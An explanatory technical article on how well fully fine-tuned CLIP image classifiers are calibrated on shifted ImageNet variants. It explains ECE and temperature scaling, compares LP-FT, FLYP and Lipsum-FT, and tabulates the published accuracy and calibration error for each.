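# Calibration of fully fine-tuned CLIP models under distribution shift

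## What does calibration mean for a CLIP classifier on shifted images?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. Each model has an image encoder and a text encoder. OpenAI trained the two together on images and their captions from the web, so that matching images and captions got similar vectors. CLIP is called a zero-shot model when it classifies images without any training on the task. The user writes a short description of each category, and the model picks the one that fits the image best.

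Many users then train CLIP further. Full fine-tuning, which can update every weight in the image encoder, makes CLIP much more accurate on a labelled dataset such as ImageNet, but it can make the model less accurate on sketches, sculptures or oddly framed photographs of the same objects. Images from the same source as the fine-tuning data are called in-distribution (ID), and images collected or styled differently are called out-of-distribution (OOD). Researchers have built several "robust" fine-tuning methods to improve ID accuracy without reducing OOD accuracy, and for some years they judged these methods almost entirely by accuracy.

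A classifier gives each answer a probability, called its confidence, which people use to decide whether to act on the answer or pass it to a human checker. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes at 80% confidence are right. A fine-tuned model can become poorly calibrated on sketches even if its accuracy on them doesn't drop.

### From an image to a probability

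For a task with $k$ classes, the text encoder $h$ turns a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", into a vector, and the image encoder $g$ turns the image $x$ into a vector of the same dimension. CLIP rescales these vectors to length one, so the inner product of an image vector and a caption vector is the cosine of the angle between them. It predicts the class whose caption has the highest cosine with the image. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, write this as a linear classifier with scores $g(x)^\top W$, where the columns of $W$ are the $k$ caption vectors.

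The wording of the caption affects the result, so practitioners average over several wordings. *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2023), which measured calibration for several fully fine-tuned versions of CLIP, uses 80 templates from OpenAI. The researchers insert each class name into all 80, encode the resulting captions and use the average vector to represent the class. They do this once, before classifying any images, so it adds no computation per image.

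The cosines still have to become probabilities. The standard tool is the softmax function, which takes a list of raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_k$, known as logits, and gives class $j$ the probability

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \exp(z_i)}.$$

An image's cosine similarities with competing captions often differ by only a few hundredths, so applying softmax to them directly would give almost equal probabilities. CLIP therefore multiplies the cosines by a constant, the logit scale, which it learned during pre-training. The pseudo-code accompanying *CLIP’s Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia* (2026) uses the usual value of 100.

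If three captions have cosine similarities of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.25 with an image, softmax without the scale gives them probabilities of about 34%, 33% and 32%. Multiplying by the scale of 100 makes the logits 30, 28 and 25, and the probabilities become about 88%, 12% and 0.6%. The top caption is the same in both cases. The confidence of zero-shot CLIP therefore depends partly on one number that pre-training fixed using web captions, without reference to the task.

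A CLIP probability also depends on the list of captions, since it measures how well one caption fits the image relative to the others. Hugging Face's example code for CLIP uses three captions (a cat, a dog and a car) and applies a softmax across them. The three probabilities add up to one even if the image shows none of these things. This dependence on the captions matters for several of the datasets researchers use to test models under distribution shift.

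### ImageNet, its variants and their label sets

Studies in this line of work all use ImageNet-1K, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, as the ID dataset. The usual OOD tests are five datasets with what Wortsman and colleagues call natural shifts, meaning the images were not altered after they were acquired, and one dataset of artificially damaged images.

| Dataset | What it holds | ImageNet classes covered |
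|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | A fresh collection that reproduces the ImageNet test set | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-R | Renditions, such as paintings and sculptures | 200 |
| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs that a ResNet-50 classified wrongly | 200 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 1,000 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in varied scenes | 113 |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet test images with added corruption | 1,000 |

ImageNet-A contains only images that ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, misclassified. Because of this selection alone, a classifier with similar weaknesses will be wrong on these images more often than its confidence suggests.

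ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption, such as fog, contrast changes and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity each, which gives fine control over the size of the shift. But Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) caution in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that results on synthetic corruptions do not always carry over to more realistic shifts, so the five natural sets are the main evidence here.

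For the three datasets with partial label sets, the evaluator must choose which classes the softmax covers. They can keep all 1,000 logits, which lets the model predict a class that never occurs in the dataset, or discard the logits of the absent classes before applying the softmax. Suppose that a softmax over all 1,000 classes on an ImageNet-R painting gives 45% to the right class, 25% to the other 199 ImageNet-R classes combined, and 30% to the 800 classes outside ImageNet-R. Discarding those 800 classes raises the probability of the right class to 0.45 / 0.70, or 64%, for the same image and model.

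Removing classes divides the probability of each remaining class by $P_S$, the total probability the model originally gave to the remaining classes. Confidence therefore rises on every image whose top class stays in the subset. Accuracy also rises, since some wrong answers are no longer available. Whether calibration looks better or worse depends on which rises more, and that can differ between models.

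Both conventions are legitimate. In a base class for ImageNet shift datasets, Apple (2024) maps the labels of the smaller sets into the full list of ImageNet classes, which fits the first convention. Oh and colleagues note that some variants contain only a subset of the classes, but they don't specify in their dataset description which softmax their calibration figures use. The code for *Finetune like you pretrain*, which introduced the FLYP fine-tuning method, builds heavily on the code of Wortsman and colleagues and tests on the same five natural shifts, so papers in this area likely share conventions. Still, it is safer to compare two methods within one paper's table than to compare absolute calibration error on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A or ObjectNet across papers.

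### Measuring the gap

Write $\hat{y}$ for the predicted class, $y$ for the true one and $\hat{p}$ for the confidence. A model is perfectly calibrated on a dataset if

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

Nobody can check this directly, because a finite test set contains very few predictions at exactly 0.8137. The usual substitute, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the $N$ predictions into $M$ bins of equal width by confidence. For each bin $B_m$ it takes the difference between the share of correct predictions, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, and the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$, and it weights the bins by the number of predictions in them:

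$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|.$$

Take two invented models, each with 1,000 predictions on the same images and three bins.

| Confidence bin | Model A: predictions | Confidence | Accuracy | Model B: predictions | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 200 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 300 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 150 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
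| 2/3 to 1 | 500 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 800 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

For Model A the sum is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.09. The model is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two. ECE adds the sizes of these errors without letting them cancel, so it exceeds the 0.07 difference between average confidence (69%) and average accuracy (62%). ECE alone does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

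Model B is more accurate than Model A, classifying 71.4% of the images correctly against 62%. But its ECE is 0.05 × 0 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.17 = 0.151, far worse than A's. A user who trusted the confidence scores in its top bin would expect about 40 mistakes among 800 predictions and would get 176. Oh and colleagues found that standard fine-tuning also makes CLIP more accurate but less well calibrated, even on ImageNet itself.

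Calibration depends on both the model and the dataset. For example, a model might be calibrated on a mixture of nine photographs to every drawing. Among its predictions at 80% confidence, it gets 82% of the photographs and 62% of the drawings right, which averages to 80% at that ratio. On drawings alone, its predictions at 80% confidence are right only 62% of the time, even though its weights and its behaviour on each kind of image haven't changed. A low ECE on ImageNet therefore doesn't guarantee a low ECE on ImageNet-Sketch, and testing only on ImageNet images can't reveal the problem.

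### What ECE misses

The best-known weakness of ECE is its dependence on the choice of bins, which Roschewitz and colleagues say also makes it sensitive to small test sets. Wide bins can hide errors, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel. Splitting each of ten equal bins into ten narrower ones can therefore only raise ECE on the same predictions or leave it unchanged. But narrower bins also add noise, which ECE counts as miscalibration. If the 7,500 images in ImageNet-A were spread evenly over 100 bins, each bin would hold 75. In a bin where the model's true accuracy is 50%, the measured accuracy would then be off by between four and five percentage points on average, purely by chance. With ten bins, the average error would be about one and a half points.

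A deeper problem with ECE is that it can be zero even when a model's confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, a classifier that is right on 62% of a dataset and reports 62% confidence for every image has an ECE of zero. A low ECE is therefore informative only alongside accuracy, and preferably with some evidence that confidence varies with difficulty.

Three other measures appear in this literature:

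- Adaptive ECE sets the bin edges so that every bin holds the same number of predictions.
- Class-wise ECE computes the gap separately for the probability of each class, including classes the model did not predict, and averages over classes.
- The Brier score is the average squared distance between the vector of predicted probabilities and the correct answer, written as a 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest.

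The Brier score needs no bins, and it penalises the uninformative classifier just described. But it mixes calibration with accuracy, so a fine-tuned model may improve its Brier score just by getting more images right. Where the bin edges fall barely changes ECE, at least for zero-shot CLIP. In *General Response*, their replies to reviewers, Oh and colleagues report an adaptive ECE of 0.0561 on ImageNet and 0.0729 over the five natural shifts, against 0.0570 and 0.0736 for ordinary ECE.

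### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair for miscalibration leaves the model's weights alone. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$\hat{\mathbf{p}} = \text{softmax}(\mathbf{z} / T).$$

A temperature above 1 makes the class probabilities more even and lowers confidence, while a temperature below 1 raises confidence. Temperature doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. In the earlier example with logits of 30, 28 and 25, a temperature of 2 lowers the top probability from 88% to 69%. For zero-shot CLIP, applying a temperature $T$ is equivalent to replacing the logit scale of 100 with $100/T$.

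The value of $T$ is chosen using held-out data. Roschewitz and colleagues describe the common approach of choosing the $T$ that minimises the negative log-likelihood, a loss that grows as the probability of the true class shrinks. Oh and colleagues instead choose the $T$ with the lowest ECE on ImageNet validation data. Both approaches apply one $T$ to every image, so they work best when the model's confidence is off by a similar amount and in the same direction across images. Whether a temperature fitted to ImageNet photographs also suits sketches has to be tested.

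### Where zero-shot CLIP starts

Most comparisons use CLIP ViT-B/16 as the baseline. It is a mid-sized model whose image encoder is a vision transformer that splits each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Oh and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.0570 for the zero-shot model on ImageNet and an average of 0.0736 over the five natural shifts. They computed the ECE separately for each shifted dataset before averaging, so overconfidence on one dataset cannot cancel underconfidence on another. They also tested a smaller CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder (RN50) and a larger one with a vision transformer (ViT-L/14).

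| Dataset | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 ECE | RN50 ECE | ViT-L/14 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3% | 0.0570 | 0.0624 | 0.0590 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.9% | 0.0548 | 0.0559 | 0.0686 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.7% | 0.0541 | 0.0530 | 0.0339 |
| ImageNet-A | 50.0% | 0.0967 | 0.2048 | 0.0640 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.3% | 0.0850 | 0.0740 | 0.1037 |
| ObjectNet | 54.2% | 0.0780 | 0.0899 | 0.0852 |
| Mean of the five shifts | 58.4% | 0.0736 | 0.0955 | 0.0711 |

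The accuracies are close to those of Wortsman and colleagues, who report 68.3% on ImageNet and 58.1% over the shifts for the same model. Most of the difference comes from ObjectNet, where they report 53.0%.

These errors are modest for a model that never trained on ImageNet labels. ViT-B/16's calibration error is five to six points on ImageNet, its close copy V2 and renditions (R), and eight to ten points on the other three sets. ImageNet is properly "in-distribution" only after fine-tuning, since the zero-shot model has seen no training data from it. That may be why the error in the table is no lower on ImageNet than on V2 or R.

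On ImageNet-Sketch, accuracy rises from 35.5% for RN50 to 48.3% for ViT-B/16 and 59.6% for ViT-L/14, but ECE worsens from 0.0740 to 0.0850 and 0.1037. On ImageNet-A, the larger models are both more accurate and better calibrated. A larger or more accurate CLIP model is therefore not necessarily better calibrated, even before fine-tuning.

Temperature scaling barely changes the zero-shot model's calibration. In *General Response*, its ECE after scaling is 0.0561 on ImageNet, slightly better than before, and 0.0752 over the shifts, slightly worse. The remaining error is evidently not the uniform kind that a single temperature can correct. The paper reports very different values after scaling, 0.0392 and 0.1217, but that row of its table is identical to FLYP's in every column. This looks like a copying error, so the figures in *General Response* are the better guide.

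Minderer and colleagues (2021) had already found, in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, that zero-shot CLIP was well calibrated for its accuracy. They compared many image classifiers at a time when researchers widely believed that more accurate networks tended to be worse calibrated, and found that several of the newest model families did not follow this trend. Their numbers on ImageNet-V2, R and A do not match the later ones, however, and a reviewer of Oh and colleagues' paper asked why.

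*General Response* names two differences between the studies. Minderer and colleagues tested RN50 and ViT-B/32, a vision transformer with larger patches than the ViT-B/16 that Oh and colleagues tested. Minderer and colleagues also sorted predictions into 100 bins instead of ten, which can raise ECE on the same predictions but cannot lower it. The studies may also differ in their use of prompt templates, because Oh and colleagues averaged over templates and could not tell whether the earlier study had.

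Their own RN50 results partly check the first explanation. On ImageNet-A, changing the backbone is enough to produce a large discrepancy, since ECE is 0.2048 for RN50 and 0.0967 for ViT-B/16 under the same procedure. On ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R the two models differ by about 0.001, so if the two studies' RN50 figures disagree there, the bins or the prompts are the more likely cause. Prompts and other setup details probably account for only a little, since a second zero-shot baseline in the same replies, from a comparison with a prompt-learning method, has an accuracy of 66.7% on ImageNet and an ECE of 0.0599, just 0.003 above the main figure.

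## How do LP-FT, FLYP and Lipsum-FT try to keep CLIP robust?

Compared with standard fine-tuning (FT), LP-FT changes the classifier's initial weights, FLYP changes the loss, and Lipsum-FT adds a penalty for drifting away from the pre-trained model. All three are mainly meant to improve OOD accuracy, so any effect on confidence is largely a by-product of the training objective.

### Standard fine-tuning

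FT begins with the zero-shot classifier. It copies the $k$ caption vectors into an ordinary linear layer, called the head, and then trains the head and the image encoder together on labelled images. The text encoder plays no further part, and the columns of the head $W$ can move away from the caption vectors they started as. Nam, Heo and Lee (2024), in *Lipsum-FT*, give the training objective as the cross-entropy loss, which in the notation used so far is

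$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\theta, W) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log \text{softmax}_y\left(W^\top g_\theta(x)\right).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the image encoder $g$, and $\text{softmax}_y$ is the probability the model gives to the true class $y$.

*Finetune like you pretrain* reports how this affects the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16. The table also includes LP-FT, FLYP and a linear probe, which trains only the head.

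| Accuracy (%) | Zero-shot | Linear probe | FT | LP-FT | FLYP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3 | 79.9 | 81.3 | 81.7 | 82.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.9 | 69.8 | 71.2 | 72.1 | 73.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.7 | 70.8 | 66.1 | 73.5 | 71.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 50.0 | 46.4 | 37.8 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.3 | 46.9 | 46.1 | 50.3 | 49.6 |
| ObjectNet | 55.4 | 52.1 | 53.3 | 58.2 | 58.7 |
| Mean of the five shifts | 58.7 | 57.2 | 54.9 | 60.3 | 60.2 |

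Fine-tuning (FT) gains 13 points on ImageNet and 9 on ImageNet-V2, a near-copy, but loses about 12 points each on ImageNet-R (renditions) and ImageNet-A. When Nam and colleagues raised the learning rate or the number of training steps, ImageNet accuracy rose further and average accuracy on the shifted sets fell further.

Cross-entropy also affects confidence. The loss for a single image is 0.105 if the true class gets 90% and 0.010 if it gets 99%, so more confidence in a right answer always lowers the loss. This would do no harm with unlimited fresh ImageNet photographs, because overconfident mistakes raise the loss sharply and the true class probabilities minimise the expected loss. But fine-tuning passes over the same images several times, and once a model classifies all of them correctly, multiplying every logit by a number above 1 lowers the loss further without changing any answer. The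 loss is computed without shifted images, so it does not directly control confidence on sketches.

### LP-FT

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, traced the lost OOD accuracy to a badly initialised head. Their remedy, linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT), has two stages:

1. Freeze the image encoder and train only the head, with cross-entropy, on the features the encoder produces.
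2. Unfreeze the encoder and train everything with the same loss, starting from the head that stage one produced.

For ImageNet, they trained each stage for five epochs (passes over the training data), so that LP-FT used the same compute as ten epochs of FT. They tried a lower range of learning rates in the second stage than for ordinary FT, and chose among the settings by ImageNet validation accuracy, without using shifted data.

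A toy model with two inputs and one feature shows why the head's starting point could matter. The feature is $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, and the head multiplies it by a number $v$ to give the prediction $v(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$. Suppose the true function is $y = 2x_1 + 2x_2$ and pre-training has found the ideal feature, $b = (1, 1)$, so the right head is $v = 2$. The fine-tuning data, however, contain only one example, $x = (1, 0)$ with the label 2.

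A linear probe keeps $b$ fixed and solves $v \times 1 = 2$. The solution, $v = 2$, is correct for every input, including those outside the training data.

If we now fine-tune everything from $v = 0$, $b_2$ stays at 1, because $x_2$ is zero in the training data and so the gradient for $b_2$ is zero. But $b_1$ and $v$ grow together, and with very small gradient steps $b_1^2 - v^2$ keeps its initial value of 1. Training stops when $v b_1 = 2$, which happens at $v \approx 1.25$ and $b_1 \approx 1.60$. The model then fits its training data perfectly, but for the unseen input $(0, 1)$ it predicts $v b_2 \approx 1.25$ when the answer is 2. Fine-tuning has increased $b_1$ but not $b_2$, and the head $v$ has adapted to the larger $b_1$. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. LP-FT avoids it here because it enters the second stage with $v = 2$ and $b = (1, 1)$, where the training error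 is already zero and the parameters don't change.

The same thing happens with many inputs and features. Let the model be $f(x) = v^\top Bx$, let the rows of $X$ be the training inputs and let $Y$ hold their labels. For squared error, the gradient with respect to the feature matrix is

$$\nabla_B \hat{L} = 2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X.$$

The gradient for the feature extractor's weights is zero when multiplied by any direction $u$ perpendicular to all the training inputs, since $Xu = 0$. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of inputs in the span of the training data but not of inputs perpendicular to that span.

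Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the OOD error of fine-tuning in this linear setting. The bound rises with the initial misalignment of the head, $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$, where $v_0$ is the starting head and $v_\star$ the ideal one. It holds throughout training, so stopping early does not avoid it. Their guarantee for LP-FT is much weaker, because they prove zero OOD error only for the case where the pre-trained features are perfect, and in that case the linear probe alone also has zero error.

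Their measurements on real networks partly agree with the theory. Living-17 has 17 animal categories, and its OOD photographs show different kinds of the same animals. On this dataset, FT moved the features of a ResNet-50 by 0.0188 on ID images and 0.0167 on OOD images. LP-FT moved them by only 0.0011 and 0.0009, so a good initial head did keep the features nearly still. But FT moved the ID features just 13% further than the OOD ones, whereas in the toy model it doesn't move features at all outside the training directions.

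The theory is also harder to apply to CLIP, because it concerns heads that start at random or at zero, while CLIP can start with a sensible head built from captions. FT from a caption head is a stronger competitor. With CLIP ViT-B/16, FT reached 52.4% on ImageNet-R in the experiments of Kumar and colleagues and 66.1% in *Finetune like you pretrain*, which used a caption head. The training settings also differed, so the head may not account for the whole gap.

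Whether LP-FT improves on a caption head is disputed. The figures below are average accuracies over ImageNet-V2, R, A and Sketch, again for ViT-B/16.

| Mean accuracy on four shifts (%) | *Finetune like you pretrain* | Nam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 59.5 | 59.3 |
| Linear probe | 58.5 | 54.4 |
| FT from the caption head | 55.3 | 57.1 |
| LP-FT | 60.9 | 53.3 |

LP-FT scores more than five points above FT in *Finetune like you pretrain*, but almost four points below it in the paper by Nam and colleagues. The disagreement starts in stage one, where the linear probe of Nam and colleagues is already four points worse than the other paper's. Stage two then adds 2.4 points in *Finetune like you pretrain* and subtracts 1.1 in the paper by Nam and colleagues. Nam and colleagues fine-tuned at a single learning rate, while *Finetune like you pretrain* describes a search over three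 learning rates and two weight decay strengths. Tuning is therefore a likely cause, though neither paper tests this.

Nam and colleagues also question the explanation. They repeated the feature measurements on CLIP's vision transformers, using ImageNet and DomainNet, a collection of photographs, paintings, clip art, infographics and sketches. The features of ID and shifted images moved by similar amounts on ImageNet, but those of shifted images moved more on DomainNet, the opposite of what the theory predicts. LP-FT reduced the movement in both cases, yet its OOD accuracy was lower than FT's. Preserving features therefore doesn't seem to be enough to keep CLIP robust.

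LP-FT freezes the encoder in stage one and adds no penalty on confidence or anything else in stage two. Both stages minimise cross-entropy, so the incentives described above apply to both. The linear probe can also lengthen or shorten the columns of the head, so the model may enter stage two with a sharper or softer softmax than zero-shot CLIP. In their main results, Kumar and colleagues compare the methods by accuracy and give no calibration score.

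### FLYP

FLYP, short for "finetune like you pretrain", drops both the separate head and the usual loss. It treats the labelled dataset as more image-caption pairs and continues CLIP's pre-training on them. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of $B$ labelled images. For ImageNet, $B$ is 512.
2. For each image, choose one of the caption templates at random and insert the class name, which turns the label "lemon" into "a photo of a small lemon", for example.
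3. Encode the images and the captions, and rescale all the vectors to length one.
4. Compute the contrastive loss and update both encoders.

After training, the model classifies images exactly as zero-shot CLIP does, with the updated encoders in place of the old ones.

Write $g_i$ for the vector of image $i$ in the batch and $h_i$ for the vector of its caption. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = \sum_{i=1}^{B} -\log \frac{\exp(g_i^\top h_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} \exp(g_i^\top h_j)} + \sum_{i=1}^{B} -\log \frac{\exp(g_i^\top h_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} \exp(g_j^\top h_i)}.$$

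The left-hand sum measures how well the model matches each image to its caption among the $B$ captions in the batch, and the right-hand sum does the same for matching each caption to its image. Both numerators contain the cosine of the true pair, and only the competitors in the denominators differ. Oh and colleagues also start from this loss in their calibration-aware method, CaRot, but divide it by $2B$ to make it an average.

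The formula omits the logit scale, without which the matching caption in a batch of 512 could never get a probability above about 1.4%.

FLYP's contrastive loss pushes each image away from the other captions in its batch, even when they describe the same class, such as two images of lemons. In a random batch of 512 images from 1,000 equally common classes, about 40% of the images share their class with at least one other image. In *Finetune like you pretrain*, correcting this apparent flaw lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on PatchCamelyon, a medical dataset where these overlaps are constant because it has only two classes.

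The paper also tested FLYP with one ingredient removed at a time. On iWildCam, a dataset of animal photographs from camera traps, freezing the text encoder lowered the ID score by 2.5 points and the OOD score by 1.3. Keeping both encoders trainable but replacing the contrastive loss with cross-entropy over the class captions lowered them by 2 and 0.6 points. Using one caption template instead of 80 made no difference on ImageNet. The paper hypothesizes that fine-tuning works best when it matches pre-training exactly, but it offers no mechanism and calls the reason for the gains an open question.

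A contrastive loss alone does not prevent feature distortion. In *TRACER*, Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyse a linear version of contrastive fine-tuning with a frozen text encoder. They show that training without a penalty replaces the image encoder's pre-trained weights within the span of the fine-tuning images and preserves them in the perpendicular directions, the same split as in the toy model above. FLYP is nonlinear and also trains the text encoder, so the result is only suggestive for FLYP.

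In the main comparison table, FLYP is 0.9 points more accurate than LP-FT on ImageNet and equally accurate on the distribution shifts. It outperforms LP-FT on the shifts only after the fine-tuned weights are averaged with the zero-shot model's, a technique called WiSE-FT.

FLYP preserves the form of CLIP's training task, but it freezes no weights and has no penalty for moving away from zero-shot CLIP. Each half of the contrastive loss is a cross-entropy, so it also rewards ever higher probabilities for the right match, and the model can produce them by widening the gaps between cosines even if the logit scale stays fixed. Collisions don't change this. If a batch contains two images of lemons, the images don't show which random template goes with which, so the loss is lowest when the model splits its probability between the two captions, but their total can still approach 100%. The loss also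 uses only the captions in the batch, while the classifier's confidence comes from a softmax over all the classes. *Finetune like you pretrain* reports accuracy and, for iWildCam, the F1 score, another measure of correct classification, but not calibration.

### Lipsum-FT

Nam and colleagues return to FT, with its caption head and cross-entropy, and add a penalty that ties the image encoder to its pre-trained state. The penalty acts on the link between images and text. They describe this link with an energy, the negative of the inner product between an image vector and a text vector:

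$$E_\theta(x, t) = -\,h(t)^\top g_\theta(x).$$

A well-matched image and text have low energy. If $\theta_0$ are the encoder's weights before fine-tuning, the energy gap is the average squared change in energy over images and texts,

$$\text{EnergyGap}(\theta, \theta_0) = \mathbb{E}_x \mathbb{E}_t \left( E_\theta(x,t) - E_{\theta_0}(x,t) \right)^2.$$

They measured the gap using 10,000 texts, each a string of eight random tokens (words or fragments of words) from CLIP's vocabulary. Fine-tuning methods with a smaller gap kept more of their accuracy under distribution shift. This is a correlation across a handful of methods, and changing the model less could produce both effects, but it was a reason to try reducing the gap directly.

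Lipsum-FT does so at every training step. It generates $M$ new random texts, encodes them with the frozen text encoder, and passes each image through both the current image encoder and a frozen copy of the original. It then adds to the cross-entropy the penalty

$$\hat{\mathcal{R}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{2M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \left( h(t_m)^\top g_\theta(x) - h(t_m)^\top g_{\theta_0}(x) \right)^2.$$

Lipsum-FT is named after "lorem ipsum", the meaningless filler text that printers use. The main experiments use 80 texts of eight tokens per step. The extra computation lengthened training by about 20%.

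Lipsum-FT uses random text rather than the class names to preserve each image's relation to language in general. If $\delta = g_\theta(x) - g_{\theta_0}(x)$ is the change in an image's vector, the penalty is half the average of $(h(t_m)^\top \delta)^2$. This is zero when $\delta$ is perpendicular to all the text vectors and large when $\delta$ alters how the image compares with many texts. The encoder can therefore adapt to ImageNet through changes that leave the image's relation to language roughly intact.

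This selectivity appears to help. When Nam and colleagues penalised the whole change, $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, accuracy was 72.0% on ImageNet-R and 43.4% on ImageNet-A. Lipsum-FT reached 75.9% and 49.9%, compared with 68.5% and 39.2% for their FT baseline. Lipsum-FT averaged 62.7% over the four ImageNet shifts they tested, 5.6 points more than FT, and was half a point better than FT on ImageNet itself.

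A test on bird species checks more directly whether the link to language survives fine-tuning. The image encoder was fine-tuned on 150 species with the caption head fixed, then tested with 50 new species added to the possible answers. Accuracy on the new species fell from 52.5% before fine-tuning to 33.6% with FT, but only to 48.5% with Lipsum-FT.

Of the three methods, Lipsum-FT comes closest to constraining confidence. Confidence depends on the gaps between an image's scores for different texts, and Lipsum-FT's penalty increases when the encoder widens those gaps. The penalty compares raw scores, whereas CAR-FT, an earlier method, compares softmax probabilities over a fixed set of texts about an image's context. Switching CAR-FT to squared differences between scores raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A from 43.7% to 49.2%, so most of Lipsum-FT's advantage there can be achieved without random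 text.

The constraint is still indirect, because the penalty uses random texts rather than the classes and doesn't cover the head $W$. Cross-entropy can therefore sharpen the softmax by lengthening the columns of $W$. The penalty also doesn't compare confidence with accuracy, so if the zero-shot model is overconfident on some kind of image, staying close to it preserves that overconfidence.

Nam and colleagues reported calibration, giving ECE and negative log-likelihood for every dataset. On ImageNet-A, for instance, Lipsum-FT had an ECE of 0.122, compared with 0.234 for FT and 0.076 for the zero-shot model.

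### What newer papers measure

Calibration has not become a standard part of the evaluation since then. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Yuan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) penalises changes in the model's outputs on artificially altered training images, and also encourages similar predictions on an image and its altered copy. Both terms could affect confidence, but the stated goals are ID performance and OOD robustness. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) discourages the encoder from activating visual features that the zero-shot model did not use for the same image. The reported gains are in interpretability and in performance on ImageNet, its shifts and transfer tasks. Neither paper lists a calibration result among its contributions, whereas Asadollahzadeh and colleagues report that TRACER improves both OOD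 accuracy and calibration.

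## Do these methods keep calibration as well as accuracy?

Of the papers that introduced the three robust methods, only the Lipsum-FT paper included calibration figures. Oh and colleagues later measured calibration for all three methods, FT and zero-shot CLIP. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with each method for ten epochs, using batches of 512 images, and tested the models on ImageNet and the five natural shifts.

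| Method | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet ECE | Mean accuracy on the shifts | Mean ECE on the shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3% | 0.0570 | 58.4% | 0.0736 |
| FT | 81.5% | 0.0884 | 57.5% | 0.2186 |
| LP-FT | 82.5% | 0.0505 | 59.9% | 0.1468 |
| FLYP | 82.7% | 0.0635 | 59.4% | 0.1836 |
| Lipsum-FT | 83.3% | 0.0384 | 61.0% | 0.0914 |

All four fine-tuned models are less well calibrated on the shifted images than zero-shot CLIP. FT does worst, with three times the calibration error and about one point less accuracy.

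LP-FT and FLYP beat the zero-shot model on the shifts by 1.5 and 1.0 points of accuracy, but LP-FT has twice the zero-shot model's calibration error there, and FLYP has two and a half times as much. A method can preserve accuracy under shift and still make the model's confidence much less reliable. Lipsum-FT comes closest to keeping both. It is the most accurate of the five models, and its ECE on the shifts is about a quarter above the zero-shot model's. Even CaRot, which Oh and colleagues designed with calibration in mind, has an ECE slightly above zero-shot CLIP's, at 0.0791.

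Calibration on ImageNet is a poor predictor of calibration under shift. LP-FT and Lipsum-FT are both better calibrated than zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but worse calibrated on the shifted sets. A developer who tested LP-FT only on ImageNet would see calibration error fall slightly, from 0.0570 to 0.0505, and miss that it doubles on the shifted sets.

*General Response* describes the FT, LP-FT and FLYP models as generally overconfident, which allows a rough estimate of their average confidence. A model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus its ECE, and it equals that sum if the model is overconfident in every bin. For FT, the sum is about 90% on ImageNet and 79% on the shifts, so its estimated confidence falls by about 11 points while its accuracy falls by 24.

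### Which shifts raise the averages

| ECE | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.0548 | 0.0541 | 0.0967 | 0.0850 | 0.0780 |
| FT | 0.1468 | 0.1164 | 0.3000 | 0.2544 | 0.2753 |
| LP-FT | 0.0894 | 0.0613 | 0.2051 | 0.1659 | 0.2124 |
| FLYP | 0.1171 | 0.0967 | 0.2435 | 0.2200 | 0.2383 |
| Lipsum-FT | 0.0516 | 0.0426 | 0.1290 | 0.1023 | 0.1315 |

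ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet together account for about 80% of the increase in calibration error over the zero-shot model for FT and FLYP, and almost 90% for LP-FT. Lipsum-FT is better calibrated than zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R, so its higher average calibration error comes entirely from the other three datasets.

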